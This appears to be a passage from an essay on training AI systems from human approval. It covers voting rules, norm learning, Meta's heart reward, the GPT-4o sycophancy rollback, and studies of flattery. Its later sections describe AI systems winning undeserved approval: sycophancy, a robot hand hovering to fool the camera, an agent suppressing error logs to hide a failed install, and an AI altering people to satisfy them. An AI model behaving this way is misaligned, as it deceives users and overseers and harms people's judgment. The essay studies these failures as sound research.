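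Even if everyone's values are decent, the reactions that reach the agent may represent those values poorly. Employees rarely show disapproval of something their manager visibly approves of. Giving everyone an equal vote limits the weight of the manager's own reaction, but not the manager's influence on how employees react. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that certain regulars could also order Cobot to ignore individual players. This was meant to reduce spam, but it gave those regulars a say in who could interact with Cobot.

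Some researchers deliberately give certain agents more influence. *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a review of methods for learning a group's norms, describes an approach called "elitism", in which the program watches only a few agents, usually ones with a higher trust value. Chatbot developers also choose between the reactions of users and those of hired raters. Steven Byrnes, who writes about human social drives, argues that people are selective too, and mostly want the approval of their "friends and idols".

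A small vocal group can dominate without any official power. Only 15 of Cobot's 254 trainers gave 50 or more reactions. If Cobot had pooled reactions into a single policy, User M's preference for roll calls would have shaped what everybody heard. Separate policies prevented this, but people who never reacted still had no influence.

People harmed out of the agent's sight are even harder to include. Shelton's method gives absent people no vote, which makes sense for a home entertainment system that chooses programmes for whoever is in the room. But some LambdaMOO users complained that Cobot had increased the amount of spam. Anyone who left the Living Room for that reason would have lost their vote, and Cobot would have kept learning from the people who didn't mind.

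### Ten pleased observers and one injured one

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a lobby fast, cross it slowly, or take a longer route around the back. Ten people in the lobby are waiting for parcels, and an eleventh is on crutches. If the robot crosses fast, it knocks over the person on crutches. If it crosses slowly, that person has to stop and let it pass. Each person's reaction falls between −10 and +10. Suppose also, for now, that the robot reads every reaction correctly.

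| Route | Each of the ten | Person on crutches | Sum | Lowest reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast through the lobby | +2 | −8 | +12 | −8 |
| Slowly through the lobby | +1 | −1 | +9 | −1 |
| Round the back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes the sum or average of people's approval goes fast. With n people waiting, going fast scores 2n − 8 and going slowly scores n − 1, so the robot goes fast whenever n is more than 7. Each extra mildly pleased person makes the injury easier to justify. Giving everyone an equal vote doesn't help much, because if they all put their whole vote on their favourite route, the robot still goes fast 10 times out of 11.

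A veto rule excludes any action that somebody rates below a fixed limit, say −5, and then picks the remaining action with the highest total rating, so the robot crosses slowly. A minimum rule picks the action whose lowest rating is highest, so the robot goes round the back. Under both rules, the injury remains unacceptable no matter how many people are waiting for parcels.

Under the minimum rule, one person's slight annoyance at having to wait outweighs the convenience of ten others. The rule also gives control to whoever complains most readily, and it requires comparing people's scales, which Shelton wanted to avoid. The veto rule ignores small complaints, but anyone who learns the limit can block an action by exaggerating.

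Under either rule, a single misreading can also decide the outcome. If software mistakes a harmless expression for severe distress 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false veto is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, with eleven observers. With a hundred observers it is 87%. The opposite error is just as plausible, because large and small fines produced similar expressions in the taxi experiment. If the robot can read only whether a reaction is positive or negative, going fast and going slowly both score ten pluses and one minus, so it can't distinguish an injury from a short wait.

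None of these rules protects someone the robot doesn't observe. If the collision happens round a corner, the robot sees only the ten people who are pleased to get their parcels early. Going fast then has the highest total approval and the highest minimum approval, and nobody vetoes it.

### Learning norms from public sanctions

The best reply to these objections is that people learn how to behave from the same flawed signals, and that nothing could replace those signals. Norms are local, they change, and most are unwritten. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) argues that agents will often have to learn a group's rules and how they work in practice, because many are invisible even to the people who follow them.

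Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, developed this idea into a theory. They define a sanction as anything people do or say that conveys social approval or disapproval. A convention is a pattern that people repeat mainly because others have done so before, such as saying "hello" when answering the phone. A behaviour is a norm if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, throughout a society. In their theory, a behaviour would stop being inappropriate if people stopped treating it that way.

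On this view, a designer cannot simply write the rules down instead, because while some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs, others are implicit. For example, people broadly agree about when someone is standing too close in a conversation, though they could not state the rule precisely. People also pick up such norms quickly. Leibo and colleagues cite studies in which two- and three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing a situation once, and then objected when others broke it.

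The theory also treats a society as a group of people who may disagree fundamentally but have ways, including norms, of keeping their conflicts under control. It rejects the search for values that everyone shares. An agent that learns norms from sanctions could fit in with a community without first settling what is right. Leibo and colleagues therefore favour many AI systems, each customizable by its own community, over a single standard for all.

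In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this process with groups of simulated agents. In one of their two games, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone benefits if the group plants a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other berries, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would also rather eat than plant. Agents can zap each other with a beam. A zapped agent freezes for a while, and loses 10 points if it is zapped again soon afterwards.

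Each agent learns in two ways:

1. A classifier looks at a situation and predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. It trains on a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding back counts as approval.
2. The agent receives a small bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts punishment, and loses a larger amount for zapping when it does not. These are added to its reward from eating berries.

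The bonus rewards agents for punishing as the group does, and the zaps discourage behaviour that the group punishes. Small accidental patterns in the early zapping therefore grow into norms. Over 20 runs, groups with this design planted a single colour more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learners and collected more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. In the second game, where agents clean up pollution, those that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but not as well as agents with access to the public record.

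Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If the agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't plant, the classifier learned to approve of planting blue, and the norm persisted. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in other games their agents might learn only harmful or deeply unfair norms. The experiment is therefore good evidence that public sanctions can coordinate a group, though not that the group will settle on a worthwhile norm.

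A norm can also look pointless and still do some good. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues), agents earned 4 points for each berry they ate. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay was so long that agents without any rules never learned to avoid the poison. In other groups, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, who could then earn 15 points by punishing it. Agents in these groups learned to avoid the poison.

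The researchers then also made a harmless berry taboo. In the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned more in total than groups with only the useful one, even though they spent effort punishing harmless behaviour. The additional taboo gave agents more practice at punishing. Once punishment had become reliable, agents learned faster which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one.

A group's sanctions can contain knowledge that none of its members has, which supports the case for learning from approval. Köster and colleagues give the example of soaking maize in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term health problems, although the people who do it often don't know why. In their own experiment, however, the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded the agents for enforcing them. An agent also could not tell from the punishments alone which of the two taboos protected it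 from poison.

### When norms change

An agent that learns from live reactions should keep up with changing norms better than one that learns from old texts. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that training on children's stories could teach outdated norms, since even ten-year-old stories may reflect parenting norms that are now out of fashion. But keeping up may be difficult in practice. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training their classifiers after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's reward rose early and then collapsed. One possible reason is that once a behaviour has disappeared, the classifier gets no new examples of it being punished and stops classifying it as wrong.

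Agents that follow the majority could also slow down changes to norms, including cruel ones. According to Leibo and colleagues, no individual can change a norm alone, but an experiment by Centola and colleagues found that a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25%. In a community of 100 people, that is 25 dissenters. If 100 agents joined, all trained on the majority's approval, and people treated them as members, the same 25 dissenters would make up only 12.5% of the community. These studies did not test such a mixed community, so this is only a possibility.

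An agent can therefore learn from sanctions what a group expects, but not whether the expectation is right. This is a weaker conclusion than that of the original argument. The group may also have learned to ignore disapproval from the people a norm harms.

### The ideal observer

Some philosophers keep the link between approval and rightness but change whose approval counts. According to ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in a 1952 paper, to call an action right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine how everyone is affected. It has no stake in the outcome, is dispassionate, judges consistently, and is otherwise like a normal person.

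Such an observer would handle most of the hard cases well. It would know how the trainee felt in the office and see the collision round the corner. It wouldn't be afraid of the manager or mistake User M's enthusiasm for the opinion of the whole room.

But no such observer exists, so nobody can record its reactions. A designer could try to predict them from the reactions of real people, but could not check the predictions. Li and colleagues could train their face reader because each visitor's key presses separately recorded what the visitor thought. No comparable record exists of what people would think if they knew everything and were perfectly impartial.

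Designers can still bring real observers somewhat closer to the ideal. In the lobby example, they could show the ten people a video of the collision, ask the injured person, and collect everyone's reactions in private a day later. Many of the +2s would probably turn negative. But each of these steps makes feedback slower and more expensive, and loses much of what made spontaneous reactions attractive. The designers also have to decide which facts to show and whom to ask, and a mistake in either decision would affect all the reactions they collect.

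In a related proposal from 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should aim for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Leibo and colleagues object that this treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding or too little time to think. People from different cultures might still disagree however much they learned.

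Ideal observers might also disagree, as the philosopher Richard Brandt objected to Firth. In the lobby, one observer might add up everyone's gains and losses and approve of the fast route, while another might give priority to whoever is worst off and disapprove. Both would know all the facts and favour nobody, so a designer would still have to choose between these two standards.

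## Users' reactions as a reward for chatbots

Cobot learned directly from the people in the room, but most of a commercial chatbot's messages get no reaction, and during training the chatbot writes many trial responses that no user sees. Developers who want to train a chatbot on users' reactions therefore use a reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did with their game-playing agents. The reward model learns from records of which past responses got a reaction, such as a heart emoji, and then scores each trial response by how likely it is to get the same reaction.

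A TAMER trainer can correct a wrong prediction with the next key press, but a chatbot can complete an entire training run based on a wrong prediction before any user can object.

The systems described here score each response separately, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0, but the chatbot can still learn strange ways to get users to react to its next response with a heart.

### Users and hired annotators

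Developers usually train reward models on the judgments of hired annotators, who compare responses according to written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that these judgments may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Users also know things that annotators can't, such as whether a suggested apology to a friend sounds like their own writing.

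Users' reactions are harder to learn from than annotators' choices. An annotator sees two responses to the same message and has to choose between them, while a user normally sees only one and usually doesn't react to it. If one response got a heart and a response in another conversation did not, the difference could come from the responses, the topics or the users' moods.

To estimate how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without comparisons, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one response from each pair and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking responses than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. This test probably understates the loss, because the labels still came from people who had seen both responses.

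Annotators' judgments are imperfect too. For *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), another Meta project, three annotators compared each pair of chatbot responses and chose the more engaging one. Reward models trained on such judgments matched a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, but when all three annotators agreed, the models matched their choice about 71% of the time. Annotators can also reward sycophancy, telling people what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which human preference data sometimes favoured responses that agreed with the user, even when they were no more truthful.

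### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal because hearts were numerous enough in total, had a clear meaning, and were linked to whether people kept using the chatbot.

The researchers compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many messages each person had sent. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up reactions, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down reactions they were 7% lower.

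This only weakly supports using hearts as a reward. People who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case getting more hearts would not make anyone come back more. A difference of 10 percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate at which users give hearts.

The reward model learned from a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. The researchers oversampled responses with hearts so that they made up 10% of the examples. A response without a heart was labeled 0 even if the user was satisfied with it. Even so, when the researchers tested the model on later conversations, it would score a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

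The researchers then checked whether the model could predict the effect of a new chatbot. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared each version's average score on 10,000 user messages with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. However, the developers had not trained any of these versions directly to earn hearts, so the model's predictions may fail for a chatbot trained to score well on it.

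For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three used a reward model for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3, both trained on annotators' judgments. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to a version in an A/B test, with at least a million user messages per version.

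| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 110 with the smaller weight and 128 with the larger one. If the link to retention held exactly, 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages would raise the odds of a user staying by only about 0.02%. The published metrics for the three versions do not include retention.

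The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, so it correctly predicted gains but seems to have overestimated both. Predictions often become too high when a system is trained to maximize them.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. If the scores follow the usual formula for comparisons, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% of the time over the smaller-weight version's and about 56% of the time over the larger-weight version's, which is a real but moderate loss. The researchers preferred the smaller weight.

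### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it replied each time with a farewell such as "Bye! Take care". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The explanation is that users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye anyway. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, but the user may have been grateful for everything that came before the goodbye. This is the credit assignment problem again, with approval for a whole conversation assigned to its last message. Because the reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, the chatbot learned to produce farewells.

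Goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts that the researchers observed. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, like those in the training data, raising their share of responses from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total number of hearts by about 2%. The researchers think most of the increase came from a change in tone. Responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

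The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users who are refused dangerous instructions are unlikely to send a heart. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. Safety violations still rose slightly in both versions trained on hearts.

The reward model also could not reliably tell true answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers only when they thought the answers were correct. People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so a wrong answer that sounds confident can get a heart too. Collecting more hearts would not fix this unless users checked the answers before reacting. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

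The researchers suggest that a better way to combine the rewards would be to count predicted hearts only when a response is already helpful enough. In a weighted sum, a large gain in predicted hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. With the suggested method, a goodbye would score well at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting. They left this method for future work.

### The GPT-4o update

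In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

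An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone lowering the standard for a good answer. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while predicted thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs have a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are

honest = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.4(1 − w) + 0.8w

The chatbot learns to answer honestly when w is below 0.4 and to flatter when w is just above that, although the honest answer still earns a higher primary reward by the same margin.

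The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour, but none of those required for release specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the model.

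The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, users' choices between responses, and how much people use the model. A chatbot that has learned to win thumbs-up reactions by flattering people should do well on the first measure, and probably on the others. The testers judged the model's behaviour by a different standard, so their doubts were evidence that the test could not provide.

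OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI did not report the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward separately. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

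OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

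### Whether people prefer flattering answers

Training chatbots on users' reactions would discourage flattery if people disliked it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments testing whether they do. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

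In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. Across the experiments, people rated the quality of the flattering responses 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

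The researchers argue that this creates a perverse incentive, because flattery raises the ratings developers use to train and sell chatbots. But they compared a chatbot that told users they were right with one that told users they were wrong. They did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral responses as support. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery.

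For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

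Two other studies suggest that this preference has limits. Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

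The researchers then had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 and with the ordinary one at 4.41. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. People may have rated the accurate version lower for its manner as well as for disagreeing, since the instructions changed both. They also never saw its advantage in accuracy, because the researchers measured accuracy on different questions.

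Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people slightly disliked extra flattery. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some decisions they talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others to one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. They rated the second chatbot as slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

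These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the amount today's chatbots show, then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to give the amount of validation that users like. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had shown no upward trend since 2024.

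Training on approval would then keep chatbots agreeing too much, without making them ever more flattering. Naveed and Fain's ordinary version took the user's side on 72% to 80% of questions in three standard tests. Answers that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time.

Trust in chatbots also varies with the kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People trusted chatbots less when they found them obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 for two measurements) and more when they found them excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. Users' reactions may therefore discourage obvious grovelling and reward enthusiasm, roughly as hearts did at Meta. They may do little to discourage a chatbot from agreeing with everything.

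### What flattering answers do to people

Users' preference for flattery matters more because flattery can make them less willing to repair a conflict. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received flattering responses rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right than those who received criticism. They also rated their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship 10% to 28% lower. The effects were smaller in live chats about real conflicts than in imagined conflicts. When people wrote to the other person in the imagined conflicts, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

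Telling people that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgment. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have noticed a fault that they could report with a thumbs-down button.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal topics every other day with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. At the end, people with the affirming chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions slightly lower than people with the neutral chatbot did (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend less time with others.

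People in this study also felt increasingly well understood by the affirming chatbot over the weeks. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later helps if people eventually discover that a flattering answer was bad, but not if they continue to enjoy the flattery.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who included decisions without a chatbot. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. If flattering advice makes people more extreme, those leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to a chatbot. The researchers asked 249 experts for predictions, and 82% expected this.

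Instead, the ordinary chatbot brought the two groups closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the person's leaning, but the other 38% and the facts it supplied apparently still helped. People also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the person's leaning, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as without a chatbot.

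This does not contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared flattering advice only with critical advice, not with no advice. An ordinary chatbot's advice can be better than none and still worse than a franker chatbot's. The topics of the advice also differed. Someone dividing money between savings and shares has less pride at stake than someone who has fallen out with a friend, and could earn more by following the advice.

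In this study, people's ratings were a weak but correct signal of which chatbot helped them more. They rated the more helpful chatbot only 0.07 points higher on perceived usefulness, a difference the researchers could detect only because they had thousands of conversations to compare. A reward model would have to pick out that difference from much larger differences in topic and mood.

### Giving users' reactions a smaller role

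Nie and colleagues show how one developer, Meta, has limited the influence of users' reactions. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much they used them. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

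Although the goal was engagement, the main reward came from annotators' comparisons, because Nie and colleagues could control the quality of annotators' judgments and considered users' reactions too noisy, even after extensive filtering. They built reward models for five kinds of user reaction, including hearts, but used only two. One predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up, and the other whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Both only helped to select which responses the chatbot should learn to imitate. The second gives no credit for a goodbye that ends the conversation, and it could reward a chatbot for keeping people talking when they would be better off stopping.

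The researchers also looked for superficial habits that might raise the score, such as long responses, emojis and stock phrases. They removed comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer these features.

Version 12 of Meta's chatbot scored higher on the reward model without pleasing people more. The reward model rated it above the previous version on 70.7% of messages from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of messages from internal testers. Emoji use had also risen sharply. When Meta released the version, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%.

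The team responded by treating too much predicted approval as a warning. It now aims for new versions that win about 60% of comparisons according to the reward model, and regards a win rate above 65% or a large gap between results for users and testers as a sign of trouble. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement began to rise again.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 was tested on the following month's data. It correctly predicted 57% of annotators' choices between responses to saved conversations and 50% of their choices in live chats, which is no better than guessing. Training on the new data as well raised these figures to 72% and 64%. Reward models probably go out of date partly because each new chatbot writes responses unlike those they have seen. Meta therefore kept collecting judgments and retraining.

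These safeguards help keep predicted engagement in line with actual engagement. They would not have caught a chatbot that people enjoyed because it agreed with them too much. Nie and colleagues tracked response characteristics such as refusals, preachiness and poor formatting, but not sycophancy. They count a rise in the share of responses with a positive tone, from about 45% to 60%, as an improvement.

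## Winning approval without deserving it

The goodbyes that earned Meta's chatbot its hearts and the flattery in the GPT-4o update both won approval that the answers did not deserve. A general argument predicts that agents trained on approval will keep finding shortcuts like these:

1. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever raises its approval signal.
2. The signal depends on the detector (the software that turns reactions into a number), on what the observers see, and on their state of mind.
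3. Some ways of influencing these are easier than doing good work.
4. A capable enough learner will therefore tend to find them.

As a formula, the second premise is

signal = D(R(V, M))

where V is what the observer sees, M is the observer's state of mind, R is the resulting reaction and D is the detector's reading of it. The quality of the agent's work does not appear in the formula. It affects the signal only through what the observer sees and feels.

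The first premise requires the agent to try a shortcut at least once, because training can't reinforce something that never happens. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding experiments in which models learned to exploit flawed checks very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for flaws. The second premise matters less when observers can check everything important. A person standing at the corridor door can see whether the parcel is there, so the robot can do little to look better than it is.

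The third premise depends on how good the agent is at the work and how good it is at faking it. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and earns +1, while an honest failure earns 0. A fake convinces the observer with probability q, which also earns +1, but earns −c if the observer sees through it. Faking pays better when

q − (1 − q)c > p, which is the same as q > (p + c) / (1 + c)

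If a robot succeeds at 60% of its deliveries and c is 1, faking is the better strategy only if it fools people more than 80% of the time. Raising c to 4 raises this threshold to 92%. If c stays at 1 but the robot's success rate is 90%, the threshold is 95%. Greater capability therefore doesn't necessarily make faking more worthwhile, since a more capable agent is usually better at the work as well as at faking it. The risk is greatest where agents improve faster at convincing people than at the task.

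### Fooling the detector

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability into far more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

In a 2003 exchange quoted in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), Yudkowsky objected that other things would satisfy such a detector, including a euphoria drug and vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He added that the plan would seem to work as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people with mannequins. In a later draft chapter, he asked whether such an AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

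Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario a contradiction because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, which even a simple neural network can learn to do. In an email to Yudkowsky, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector more accurate than people.

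Hibbard was right that a superintelligent AI could tell a drawing from a real happy face, but if the detector scores the drawing as a happy face, the AI still gets the reward. The detector learned from a limited set of labelled smiles and frowns, and many rules fit those examples, including some that count drawings as smiles. Hibbard's reply works only if the detector is right about everything the AI could produce, including things nobody imagined when they trained it, and good results on ordinary faces are weak evidence of that.

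By 2004, Hibbard had replaced the fixed detector with one that would keep learning from the agreement of the people it currently recognised. People could then correct its mistakes, but their agreement would be another reaction that the agent could try to influence.

Hibbard later gave up the idea for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he concedes that an AI rewarded for human satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. By then the target was "long-term life satisfaction" rather than smiles, but the same problem applied. He considered the smiley-face argument moot because even a perfect detector would not prevent the AI from changing the people it observes.

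Present-day detectors make more ordinary mistakes, such as classifying laughter at the coffee robot's errors as approval. One remedy is to keep collecting human judgments during training. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This should focus human judgments where the models are least reliable, but it made the results worse on some tasks. It also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

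### Looking good to someone who sees only part

An agent can also win undeserved approval when the detector works perfectly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that Amodei and colleagues reported in 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that people watching on screen thought it was holding the object. The agent could learn this without any concept of a camera, by moving there by chance and receiving approval. The developers dealt with the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

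Lang and colleagues analyzed the general case in which evaluators see only part of what an agent does. In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, install it with a command that discards any error messages, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

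Some invented values show how this affects training. Suppose that a working installation is worth +5, a failure with a visible error −3, a hidden failure −4 and skipping 0, and that the installation works half the time. When there is no mention of CUDA, a trusting evaluator puts the chance that the agent hid a failure at 10%, and a suspicious one puts it at 90%.

| The agent's choice | True value | Value to a trusting evaluator | Value to a suspicious evaluator |
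|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Install and discard errors | +0.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |
| Skip | 0 | −0.4 | −3.6 |

The agent learns from the trusting evaluator's feedback to discard errors, even though installing normally is better. With these values, the agent would learn to install normally only if the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 75%.

Suspicion creates a different problem if the installation works only 10% of the time. The agent should then skip it, since installing normally is worth −2.2 on average. But the suspicious evaluator sees skipping as a likely hidden failure and values it at −3.6, so the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means doing worse to avoid looking bad. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much they did last week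 and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They use the term deceptive inflation for the opposite error, in which an agent gains approval by making people overestimate how well it did.

They proved that an agent trained on such feedback must show at least one of these two faults whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. The reasoning is short. For any way of behaving,

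apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

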